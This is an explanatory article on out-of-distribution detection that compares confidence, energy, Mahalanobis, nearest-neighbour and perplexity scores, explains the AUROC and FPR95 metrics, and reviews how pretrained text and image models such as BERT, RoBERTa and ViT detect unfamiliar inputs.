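# How large-scale pretraining changes out-of-distribution detection

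## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is it measured?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying inputs that come from a different distribution than the data that defines a model's task. Researchers call data from the task's distribution in-distribution (ID). A system that detects an OOD input can abstain or hand the case to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should alert the driver and hand over control when it encounters a scene or object that was not in its training data.

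An ordinary classifier must assign every input to one of the classes it was trained on. A network trained on ten kinds of object returns ten probabilities that sum to one for any picture, so it gives a photograph from an eleventh class one of the ten labels, often with high confidence. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) gave a picture of a house number to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The network assigned a probability of 0.99 to one of its ten classes, compared with 1.0 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 image.

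A related problem is error detection, which means determining whether the classifier's answer is wrong. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats the two problems together. They differ because a classifier can be wrong about an ordinary input and right about an unusual one.

### Kinds of shift

In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that the task does not include. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) gives the example of a flight-booking dialogue system that receives a request for meal vouchers. In a non-semantic shift (also called a "background" or "covariate" shift), the classes stay the same but the style, source, length or subject matter changes. For example, a classifier trained to tell positive from negative film reviews might receive book reviews, in which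 "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise but "book" has replaced "movie".

Real shifts usually change both the classes and the style, and so do many test sets. For instance, some researchers pair datasets built for different tasks, such as film reviews as ID and news articles as OOD. Such pairs are easy to assemble but arguably unrealistic, since people mostly know what a system is for and rarely send a news article to a film-review classifier.

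A second distinction is how closely the new inputs resemble the task data. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) considers a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes include mammals, fish, flowers, household devices and vehicles. Images of street-view house numbers (the SVHN dataset) are far-OOD for this classifier because they clearly don't belong to any of these classes. CIFAR-10 images are near-OOD because its trucks and deer look much like the vehicles and mammals in CIFAR-100, even though the two datasets share no class.

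The benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022) defines near-OOD and far-OOD a little differently. Its near-OOD sets have only a semantic shift, while its far-OOD sets also have an obvious change of style or domain. A good far-OOD result may therefore reflect sensitivity to style as much as to unknown classes. Keeping the classes separate also takes some manual work. *OpenOOD* removed 2,502 images from one of its near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100 because their content overlapped with CIFAR-100 classes.

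Whether a detector *should* flag a non-semantic shift depends partly on whether the model stays accurate on the shifted inputs. A model can stay accurate without being able to detect the shift, and Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured the two abilities separately in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. In one experiment from *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, a sentiment classifier trained on short film reviews reached 94.4% accuracy on Yelp reviews of businesses, slightly above its 93.8% on film reviews. Flagging every Yelp review would have discarded many correct answers, and the paper suggests adapting the model to the new domain instead in such cases. But in the same experiments, the accuracy of a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another fell from 90.1% to 67.5% when the sentence pairs came from another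 source. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, therefore defend rejecting such inputs where wrong answers have serious consequences.

Both positions seem right for some deployments, so a detection score on a non-semantic shift needs to be reported with accuracy. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) added a "full-spectrum" setting that tests generalisation and detection together, which was a significant challenge for every approach then available.

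### What pretraining adds

Pretraining means training a model on a large general corpus before anyone specifies the task. It yields an encoder $\phi$ that turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $z=\phi(x)$, the input's features. Five training objectives recur in the literature:

- Supervised pretraining teaches the model to predict human-assigned labels; the Vision Transformer (ViT) that Fort and colleagues used had learned from ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection with roughly 21,000 categories.
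- Masked-token pretraining hides some of the words in a text and trains the model to fill them in, as with the language models BERT and RoBERTa.
- Next-token pretraining trains the model to predict each word, or piece of a word, from those before it, as with GPT-2 and the large language models that followed.
- Self-distillation trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network on a different view of the same image, with no labels at all. The DINO models use it, and their latest generation, DINOv3, has a teacher of 7 billion parameters according to *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026).
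- Contrastive image-text pretraining pulls the features of an image towards those of its own caption and away from those of other captions; CLIP learned this way from 400 million image-text pairs.

The encoder can then be used in several ways. Fine-tuning continues training it on the task data, which changes its weights. Linear probing keeps the encoder frozen, meaning its weights don't change, and trains only a linear classifier on its features. A detector can also measure distances between the frozen features directly, without a classifier. Linear probing is still common. For example, *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) trains probes on frozen DINOv3 features, with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID data, the other CIFAR dataset as near-OOD data, and SVHN as far-OOD data.

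Pretraining also makes the meaning of "out-of-distribution" less clear. A network trained from scratch is trained only on the task's data, so an OOD input is one unlike anything in training. CLIP, however, has very likely processed images of nearly every common object. Miyai and colleagues therefore define an input as OOD for CLIP if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named. If the task is to tell cats from horses, a dog is OOD, however many dogs were in the pretraining data. This makes detection with a pretrained model a somewhat different problem, since the encoder may have excellent features for the inputs it is supposed to flag.

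### The scores

Nearly every detector computes a novelty score $s(x)$ and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. (Many papers flip the sign and speak of a confidence score that is low for novel inputs. Nothing hangs on it.) The usual summary of how well a score works, before anyone picks a threshold, is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it has a simple meaning:

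$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s(x_{\text{OOD}})>s(x_{\text{ID}})\big)$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input gets a higher novelty score than a random in-distribution (ID) input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. A classifier with $K$ classes computes a raw number $f_c(x)$, called a logit, for each class $c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the novelty score is the largest of these with its sign reversed:

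$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}},\qquad s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=-\max_c\,p(c\mid x)$$

MSP can be badly wrong as a probability of being correct and still rank inputs usefully. Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged that their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, even though noise contains no digit to identify. Yet the AUROC for digits against noise was 90%, because most real digits received even higher confidence.

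The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed, uses the same logits without normalising them:

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_{c=1}^{K}e^{f_c(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, usually 1, and higher energy indicates a more novel input. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels from the fraction, but lowers the energy by that constant. Energy therefore uses the overall level of the logits, which MSP ignores and which tends to be higher for familiar inputs. The house number and the ordinary CIFAR-10 image above had nearly identical confidences of 0.99 and 1.0, but their energies were −7.11 and −11.19.

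Neither of these scores looks at the features directly. The Mahalanobis distance does. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, modelled the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own centre $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The matrix records how widely the features spread around their class centres in each direction. The novelty score is the squared distance to the nearest centre, measured in units of that spread:

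$$s_{\text{class}}(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

A two-dimensional example with a single class shows the effect of $\Sigma^{-1}$. Suppose the ID features have mean (0, 0), variance 4 along the first axis and 0.04 along the second, and no correlation between the axes. The point (2, 0) has squared Mahalanobis distance $2^2/4=1$, which is an ordinary deviation. The point (0, 1) is half as far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is $1^2/0.04=25$. It is five standard deviations from the mean along an axis where the ID features hardly vary.

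Lee and colleagues also refined the method by slightly perturbing the input and by taking a weighted sum of distances from several layers of the network. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and a threshold that accepted 95% of it, MSP detected 32% of the house numbers, the plain distance 55%, and the distance with both refinements 96%. "Mahalanobis" results in two papers may therefore come from rather different detectors.

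The class-wise version needs labels. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, drop the labels and fit one Gaussian to all the ID features at once:

$$s_{\text{global}}(x)=(z-\mu)^\top(\Sigma_{\text{all}}+\lambda I)^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma_{\text{all}}$ now come from the whole unlabelled set, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse from becoming very large in directions with almost no variance. Without labels, the score can miss novel inputs that fall between classes. Suppose two equally common classes have features along a line, centred at −5 and +5, each with variance 1. A novel input at 0 has a class-wise squared distance of 25 but a label-free distance of 0, because it lies at the mean of the pooled data. How often real novel inputs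 fall into such gaps depends on the encoder, so how well the label-free score works has to be tested experimentally.

Both versions assume that Gaussians describe the features tolerably well. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test of normality on the features of a trained classifier, and the features failed it. Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and takes the distance from the new input to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the ID training examples:

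$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x)=\lVert \bar z-\bar z_{(k)}\rVert_2,\qquad \bar z=\frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert_2}$$

They used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=200$ for CIFAR-100. On one network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, with the threshold again set to accept 95% of ID images, the nearest-neighbour score missed 29% of OOD images on average over five test sets, and the Mahalanobis distance missed 38%. However, the Mahalanobis distance was far better on house numbers (9% missed against 28%) and far worse on photographs of places (84% against 48%). Rankings of scores depend heavily on the kind of novelty tested, so a claim that one score beats another is doubtful until it has held up on several kinds.

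Text offers one more option. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and perplexity summarises how improbable a text of $T$ tokens is under that model:

$$s_{\text{PPL}}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

Averaging over tokens keeps long texts from looking novel just because they are long. The language model has usually had some training on the ID texts, so their style counts as normal.

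Perplexity and MSP respond to different changes in a text. A classifier estimates the probability of a label given the input, so its confidence ideally doesn't depend on features that carry no information about the label, such as whether a review concerns a film or a restaurant. Perplexity depends on every word. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports results that fit this account. For film reviews against Yelp reviews, a non-semantic shift, perplexity had an AUROC of 98.7% and MSP only 57.5%, close to chance. For five news categories against 36 unseen ones, a semantic shift, MSP had 78.9% and perplexity 60.2%. Perplexity can also miss an odd text that repeats phrases, because repeated phrases are easy to predict and make the text look normal.

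### From a ranking to an alarm

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks OOD inputs above ID inputs, but a detector in use needs a threshold, and even one with a high AUROC can make many mistakes at any threshold. If the novelty scores of ID and OOD inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same variance and means $d$ standard deviations apart, the AUROC equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 96% then corresponds to $d\approx2.48$. Catching 95% of OOD inputs requires a threshold 1.645 standard deviations below their mean, which is only 0.83 standard deviations above the ID mean. About 20% of ID inputs score higher than that and would raise false alarms. The false alarm rate is about 43% at an AUROC of 90% and about 5% at 99%, so a gain of a few points near the top of the scale can matter more than a larger gain lower down.

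Papers report this kind of error as FPR95 or FAR95 (false positive rate, or false alarm rate, at 95%), but these names cover two different quantities. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold to flag 95% of the OOD examples, then count the ID examples it wrongly flags. Chen and colleagues set it to accept 95% of the ID examples, then count the OOD examples it wrongly accepts. Both papers use the name FAR95 and study pretrained text classifiers, and a lower number is better in both, so it is easy to compare their figures by mistake.

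The two quantities are equal in the equal-variance case above, but not in general. Suppose the ID scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD scores have mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The AUROC is again about 96%, but the FAR95 is about 24% under the convention of Hendrycks and colleagues and about 12% under that of Chen and colleagues. AUROC does not depend on this choice because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out, swapping the roles of the two groups and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

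Papers do not all use the same convention. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement-learning systems, reports the false alarm rate on clean data when 95% of OOD inputs are detected. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), like Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, reports the share of OOD inputs missed when 95% of ID inputs are accepted. The second convention is more practical because, as Sun and colleagues note, the threshold can be set from ID data alone, and an operator normally has only ID data before the first OOD input arrives. A safety engineer might prefer the first, which measures how many false alarms must be tolerated to catch nearly all OOD inputs, but setting its threshold requires a sample of those inputs.

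AUROC and FPR95 can also disagree about which detector is better. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with the energy score on their CIFAR-10 network, the average AUROC over six OOD sets rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, while the share of missed OOD inputs fell from 51% to 33%. On house numbers, the AUROC got worse by about a point even though the share of misses fell from 48% to 36%. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the detector with the best AUROC also had the fewest false alarms for eight of nine kinds of anomaly, so such disagreements may be uncommon, though it is hard to predict where they will arise.

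*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) argues that the standard metrics give too little weight to the choice of threshold. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be the same whether the scores for familiar and novel inputs are barely separated or far apart. When they are barely separated, a slightly misplaced threshold causes many more errors. The paper proposes a metric, the Area Under the Threshold Curve, that explicitly penalises poor separation. Most published comparisons still use AUROC and one of the two versions of FPR95, neither of which accounts for how rare novel inputs are in practice.

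## Do pretrained text classifiers detect unfamiliar inputs better than models trained from scratch?

Mostly they do, although the size of the advantage depends heavily on the task and on the novelty score. The comparison that later papers build on comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who in 2020 trained eleven classifiers on SST-2, a set of short film reviews labelled positive or negative. They then gave each classifier texts from five other datasets:

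- posts from 20 Newsgroups, on subjects such as computer hardware, motorcycles and space
- English sentences from WMT16, a translation dataset
- image captions from Multi30K
- sentence pairs from RTE and SNLI, two datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another

The novelty score was MSP. FAR95 here counts the film reviews wrongly flagged, so a random score gets 95%.

The simplest classifier used a bag of words, which records the words in a text and ignores their order. Six others started from word2vec or GloVe, which assign each word a fixed vector learned from a large corpus. These classifiers averaged the vectors, read them in sequence with a recurrent network (an LSTM), or scanned short windows of words with a convolutional network (a ConvNet). The rest were fine-tuned Transformers. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns are averages over the five foreign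 datasets.

| Encoder | Accuracy on film reviews | Mean FAR95 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 88.4 | 54.2 |
| word2vec, averaged | 81.4 | 86.2 | 51.8 |
| word2vec + LSTM | 87.5 | 92.2 | 49.3 |
| word2vec + ConvNet | 85.3 | 66.9 | 69.5 |
| GloVe, averaged | 80.3 | 76.9 | 64.5 |
| GloVe + LSTM | 87.4 | 85.4 | 60.4 |
| GloVe + ConvNet | 84.8 | 63.1 | 72.5 |
| BERT Base | 91.9 | 33.0 | 88.1 |
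| BERT Large | 93.6 | 30.5 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 43.0 | 88.7 |

DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, had an average FAR95 of 42.5% and an average AUROC of 83.1%, so every Transformer beat every older model on both averages. But even BERT Large flagged almost a third of ordinary film reviews when set to catch 95% of texts that weren't film reviews.

### How a score can be worse than chance

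On newsgroup posts, the bag-of-words classifier had an AUROC of 17%, so a random post would get higher confidence than a random film review 83% of the time. Its FAR95 was 100%.

A sentiment classifier is trained only to be right about film reviews, so nothing in training stops it from being more confident on other text. Length may be one cause. Suppose a classifier adds up one weight per word, and the weights in an irrelevant text are random with a standard deviation of 0.3. The sum then has a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt n$ for $n$ words. That is 1.2 for a 16-word text and 6 for a 400-word post, and sums of that size correspond to confidences of 77% and 99.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it can't fully account for the result. Averaging word vectors stops the sum from growing with length, yet the averaged word2vec classifier still had an AUROC of 19% on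 the same posts.

Reversing the score would raise the AUROC from 17% to 83%, but an operator who has only film reviews cannot know that the score needs reversing. Reversal would lower the same classifier's AUROC on Multi30K captions from 77% to 23%.

### Why RoBERTa leads on one metric and trails on the other

RoBERTa has the best mean AUROC in the table by a negligible margin, but its FAR95 is clearly worse than either BERT model's. The worse FAR95 is due to two datasets, Multi30K and WMT16, where RoBERTa had 61% and 65%, against 22% and 48% for BERT Base. On the other three datasets, RoBERTa averages 29% and BERT Base 32%.

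AUROC averages over all pairs of texts, whereas this version of FAR95 depends on the few foreign texts that are hardest to catch. Suppose a detector separates 90% of foreign texts perfectly and gives the other 10% the same scores as film reviews. Its AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. To catch 95% of foreign texts, it must also catch half of the hard ones, which means flagging half of the film reviews. A detector with the same AUROC, but with Gaussian scores of equal variance for both groups, would flag only about 25% of the reviews. RoBERTa's results on the captions fit the first pattern, with an AUROC of 89% but a FAR95 of 61%, so it probably gave a minority of captions very high confidence.

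### What the comparison does not isolate

Only the bag-of-words classifier in this comparison had no pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that GloVe was trained on far more text than BERT, roughly 840 billion tokens against 3 billion, so the amount of text alone can't explain the Transformers' advantage. The advantage might come from pretraining a whole network that represents words in context, whereas word2vec and GloVe supply only one fixed vector per word.

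The architecture changed too, and architecture matters a great deal here. With the same word2vec vectors, replacing the LSTM by a ConvNet lowered the FAR95 by 25 points. Moving from the best ConvNet to BERT Base lowered it by 30. The control one would want is a Transformer of BERT's size trained on SST-2 alone, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not include one. (It would probably be a poor classifier, with only 67,000 or so training examples, which raises its own problems of interpretation.)

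Better accuracy is a less likely explanation, because the LSTMs were more accurate on film reviews than the ConvNets but much worse at detection. Similarly, *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (2022) found that ensembles of LSTMs sometimes matched fine-tuned BERT models at the tasks themselves, but LSTM-based models seemed to struggle to separate ID from OOD texts by their uncertainty.

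All of this work used encoders from 2018 to 2020. The largest, RoBERTa-Large, has 355 million parameters. It is uncertain how well the exact figures apply to newer encoders.

### A smaller gap for user requests

The older models look much better when the task is to recognise what a user wants from a dialogue system. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) tested models on three datasets of such requests, whose classes are called intents. CLINC150 has 150 intents and 1,000 test queries that fit none of them. ROSTD has 12 intents, and its OOD part is mainly subjective, vague or over-emotional utterances. SNIPS has seven intents, some of them held out as OOD. The LSTM and ConvNet again used GloVe vectors. The table gives mean AUROC over ten runs, in percent.

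| Encoder and score | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, MSP | 91.5 | 94.2 | 92.4 |
| LSTM, MSP | 90.9 | 73.7 | 81.7 |
| ConvNet, MSP | 94.1 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| ConvNet, Mahalanobis | 95.2 | 98.1 | 87.1 |
| RoBERTa, MSP | 97.1 | 99.3 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4 | 99.8 | 97.6 |

With MSP, RoBERTa beat the GloVe ConvNet by 3 points on CLINC150, compared with 16 points in the film-review test. A plausible reason for the smaller gap is that CLINC150's familiar and unfamiliar requests are both short messages to an assistant, which removes the mismatch in length that may have made the older models less accurate on newsgroup posts. The larger number of classes, 150 rather than two, is a less plausible reason because more classes don't always help. The bag-of-words model scored 98.0% on ROSTD when the experimenters merged the dataset's 12 intents into three, up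 from 94.2%.

A three-point gain in AUROC still matters when AUROC is already high. At a threshold that catches 95% of the OOD queries in CLINC150, the ConvNet with MSP flagged 26.4% of legitimate queries. Switching the ConvNet to the Mahalanobis distance reduced this to 16.4%, switching to RoBERTa but keeping MSP reduced it to 11.6%, and doing both reduced it to 6.8%. However, the Mahalanobis distance isn't reliable with every encoder. On SNIPS, it lowered the ConvNet's average AUROC by more than six points, with large variation between runs.

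Podolskiy and colleagues looked for the reason in the geometry of the features. After fine-tuning on CLINC150, the class centres in RoBERTa's feature space were nearly at right angles to each other (mean cosine similarity 0, against 0.35 for the ConvNet), and the queries lay close to their own centres. The Mahalanobis distance can be rewritten along the principal directions of the ID features:

$$s(x)=\min_c\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{y_i(z-\mu_c)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

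Here $y_i$ is the component of the deviation $z-\mu_c$ along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the ID features in that direction. The ID queries varied mainly along about as many directions as there were classes. The OOD queries stood out in the remaining directions, where $\lambda_i is tiny and even a small deviation adds a lot to the distance. This pattern did not appear in the ConvNet or in RoBERTa before fine-tuning, though *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) argues for detection with pretrained models without fine-tuning.

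RoBERTa's remaining mistakes were often understandable. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector accepted a request to read a friend's message, which no intent covers. Some of the worst apparent errors were faults in the dataset, such as a request for today's weather forecast that was labeled OOD even though the dataset has a weather intent.

### Better scores for the same network

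The film-review test shows even more clearly how much MSP leaves unused. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on SST-2 and tested it on six foreign datasets, four of which Hendrycks and colleagues had also used. MSP had a mean AUROC of 88.9% over five runs, almost identical to the 88.7% from 2020. With a threshold that accepted 95% of film reviews, it missed 61.3% of the foreign texts. (This is the opposite version of FAR95, so it does not compare with the 43.0% above.)

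The Mahalanobis distance on the same network raised the AUROC to 96.9% and cut misses to 18.3%. On the Multi30K captions, where RoBERTa had done so badly in 2020, misses fell from 57.3% to 5.5%. So RoBERTa's features distinguished the captions from film reviews, and most of the weakness was in the confidence score.

Zhou and colleagues also changed the training. Alongside the usual classification loss they added a contrastive loss that acts on the distances between the features $h_i$ of the examples in a training batch:

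$$\mathcal L_{\text{pos}}=\sum_i\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\lVert h_i-h_p\rVert^2,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{neg}}=\sum_i\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{n\in N(i)}\big(\xi-\lVert h_i-h_n\rVert^2\big)_+$$

$P(i)$ contains the other examples of the same class as example $i$, and $N(i)$ contains the examples of different classes. The first term pulls each class into a tight cluster. The second term pushes two examples of different classes apart and becomes zero once their squared distance exceeds the margin $\xi$. The margin is the largest squared distance between any two examples of the same class in the batch, so it doesn't need to be tuned on OOD data. Hopefully, texts from outside the task will fall into the empty space between the clusters.

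With the margin loss and the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC on SST-2 reached 99.9% and misses fell to 0.6%, while classification accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 points. The same network with MSP still missed 49.2%. Averaged over SST-2 and three other tasks, misses were 35.0% for MSP, 7.3% for the Mahalanobis distance, and 1.7% for the Mahalanobis distance with the margin loss. A more standard contrastive loss slightly increased the average misses of the Mahalanobis distance. Because every network in the study was pretrained, these results don't show how much an unpretrained classifier would have gained from the same methods.

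### Detection without labels

A classifier's confidence mixes what the encoder knows with what the labels taught it. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, removed the labels and gave the detector only a set of ID texts. For each of the encoder's 12 layers they computed the squared Mahalanobis distance $M_\ell(x)$ from the mean of the ID features, and combined the distances into one score:

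$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{12}w_\ell M_\ell(x)$$

A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around a single group of examples, set the weights $w_\ell$ using only the ID texts. The baseline fit the same kind of boundary to TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give rare words more weight.

With film reviews as ID data and four of the five foreign datasets from 2020 as OOD data, frozen RoBERTa features reached an AUROC of 99.8%, BERT features 93.3%, and TF-IDF features 78.0%. On the same four datasets, the best ConvNet from 2020 averaged 72% with MSP. TF-IDF with a suitable detector thus did somewhat better than a neural classifier with MSP, which suggests that MSP was partly responsible for the 2020 baselines' poor results. RoBERTa features still scored about 22 points higher than TF-IDF.

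On CLINC150 without its intent labels, RoBERTa scored 78.6% and TF-IDF 58.5%, but RoBERTa's advantage depended on the Mahalanobis distance. When Xu and colleagues used the Euclidean distance instead, RoBERTa fell to 56.9%, slightly below TF-IDF, and its best single layer reached only 59.9%. This is the closest these experiments come to showing no benefit from pretraining.

The TF-IDF detector accepted a question about who sells a brand of paper plates, because an intent for placing orders includes requests to buy paper plates. A detector built on one layer of BERT rejected that query but accepted a question about solving algebraic equations, apparently because it began with "can you tell me how to", a common opening in the training data. The detector using the 12-layer score rejected both. All three accepted "what oil is best for chicken", which resembles the recipe questions.

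Further training on unlabelled text raised RoBERTa's AUROC on CLINC150 to 84.4%. Podolskiy and colleagues got 91.5% using a bag of words and intent labels, on what appears to be the same test split. For requests like these, knowing the boundaries between intents seems to help detection more than pretraining does.

### Pretrained confidence can also fall below chance

In the 2020 test, MSP from pretrained Transformers beat chance on every dataset, but it does not beat chance on every shift. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compares MSP from a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base with perplexity from a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a generative model of about the same size, on 14 pairs of datasets. Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 pairs with a mainly non-semantic shift, and MSP did better on both pairs with a semantic shift.

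A short derivation shows why an ideal classifier's confidence ignores the background. Split a text's features into a semantic part $\phi_s$, which depends on the label $y$, and a background part $\phi_b$, which does not, and assume the two are independent. Then

$$p(y\mid x)\propto p(\phi_b\mid y)\,p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)\propto p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)$$

The background part drops out of the classifier's prediction because $p(\phi_b\mid y)=p(\phi_b)$ is the same for every label, and better pretraining can't restore it. With RTE as the ID data and SNLI as the OOD data, maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an AUROC of 45.1%, which is worse than chance. The classifier was more accurate on SNLI (82.0%) than on RTE (75.1%), so its higher confidence on SNLI was appropriate for a user who cared only about correct answers.

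In the same study, a simple bag-of-words classifier trained on labelled examples from both datasets of each pair told RTE and SNLI apart with an AUROC of 99.7%, and it exceeded 96% on every other non-semantic pair. The words alone were thus nearly enough to separate these datasets when a detector had examples of both. But the classifier reached only 72.0% when separating the five familiar news categories from the unseen ones, below the 78.9% that RoBERTa's confidence achieved without any OOD examples. All the categories came from the same news site, so vocabulary was presumably less useful for telling them apart.

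Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test with their own method. They held out one class at a time from 20 Newsgroups and from a dataset of questions sorted into six types, and trained RoBERTa-Large on the remaining classes. No combination of loss and score reached an AUROC of 80%. The margin loss, which had nearly eliminated misses on texts from other tasks, improved the Mahalanobis distance by only about one point. On the question dataset, it increased the share of misses from 56% to 61%.

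## How much does pretraining help when the new inputs closely resemble the familiar ones?

The effect of pretraining is easier to isolate with images than with text, because the same network can learn a task with or without it. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) makes this comparison with a Wide ResNet, a type of convolutional network. For the CIFAR tasks, one copy started from random weights and trained for 100 passes through the data. The other first learned to sort shrunken ImageNet images into 1,000 classes, then trained on the task for 10 passes.

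With MSP as the score, pretraining raised the AUROC from 69.4% to 83.1% for CIFAR-100 and from 91.5% to 94.5% for CIFAR-10. For Tiny ImageNet, it rose only from 71.8% to 73.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues had removed Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes from the pretraining data for that experiment, so the CIFAR gains may come partly from overlap between the pretraining and task classes.

These figures are averages over OOD sets such as random noise, textures and photographs of places, most of which look nothing like the task data. They show that pretraining helps a nearly identical network, but they provide little evidence about near-OOD inputs.

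### CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10

In 2021, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the best published AUROC was about 85% when the OOD data was CIFAR-10, while several methods came close to 99% when it was images of house numbers. Fort and colleagues took a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned all its weights on CIFAR-100, and computed the class-wise Mahalanobis distance on the features just before the final layer. The AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 95.5%, or 96.2% for a version with a ResNet-50 in front of the transformer. MSP gave about 92% for both models. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the Mahalanobis distance reached 98.4% and 98.5%, respectively.

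That is a large gain, but the detector still made many errors. When set to catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the better network wrongly flagged 18.7% of ordinary CIFAR-100 images with the Mahalanobis distance and 37.7% with MSP. The same network had an AUROC of 97.8% on house numbers, 99.0% on textures and 94.0% on photographs of places. CIFAR-10 was therefore no longer much harder than the far-OOD sets, and it was easier than the photographs of places.

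Fort and colleagues also tried the task by hand, looking at 20 images at a time and clicking on those that belonged to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Over 3,780 images, their AUROC was 95.9%. The transformer's was 98.5% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, as in the human test, and 96.2% with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set. But a click is a yes-or-no answer, and the AUROC of yes-or-no answers is the average of the success rates on the two groups of images, so the human's average success rate was about 96%. When the transformer caught 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, it wrongly flagged 6.9% of the CIFAR-10 images, for an average success rate of about 94%. At that threshold, the human did slightly better, working from the class names alone. The paper acknowledges that this comparison is informal.

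Some of the transformer's remaining errors came from the datasets. The CIFAR-10 images that the CIFAR-100 detector scored as most familiar included a fox labeled "cat" and a kangaroo labeled "deer". CIFAR-100 has fox and kangaroo classes, so accepting these images was correct. The next most familiar images were cars and trucks that resembled CIFAR-100's buses and streetcars. Many images in CIFAR-10's "automobile" class show vans, which also appear in CIFAR-100's "bus" class. No detector can reliably separate such images, so differences between AUROCs near 100% probably mean little on this pair of datasets.

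### What did the work?

The jump from 85% to 96% came with a new architecture, a much larger pretraining set and human labels for that set. Fort and colleagues varied some of these factors. Every network in the table was pretrained, then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, and the OOD data are CIFAR-10. Figures are percentages.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
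| BiT, ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 |
| BiT, wide ResNet-101 | 91.6 | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4 | 95.3 | 90.2 |
| ViT | 91.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 |
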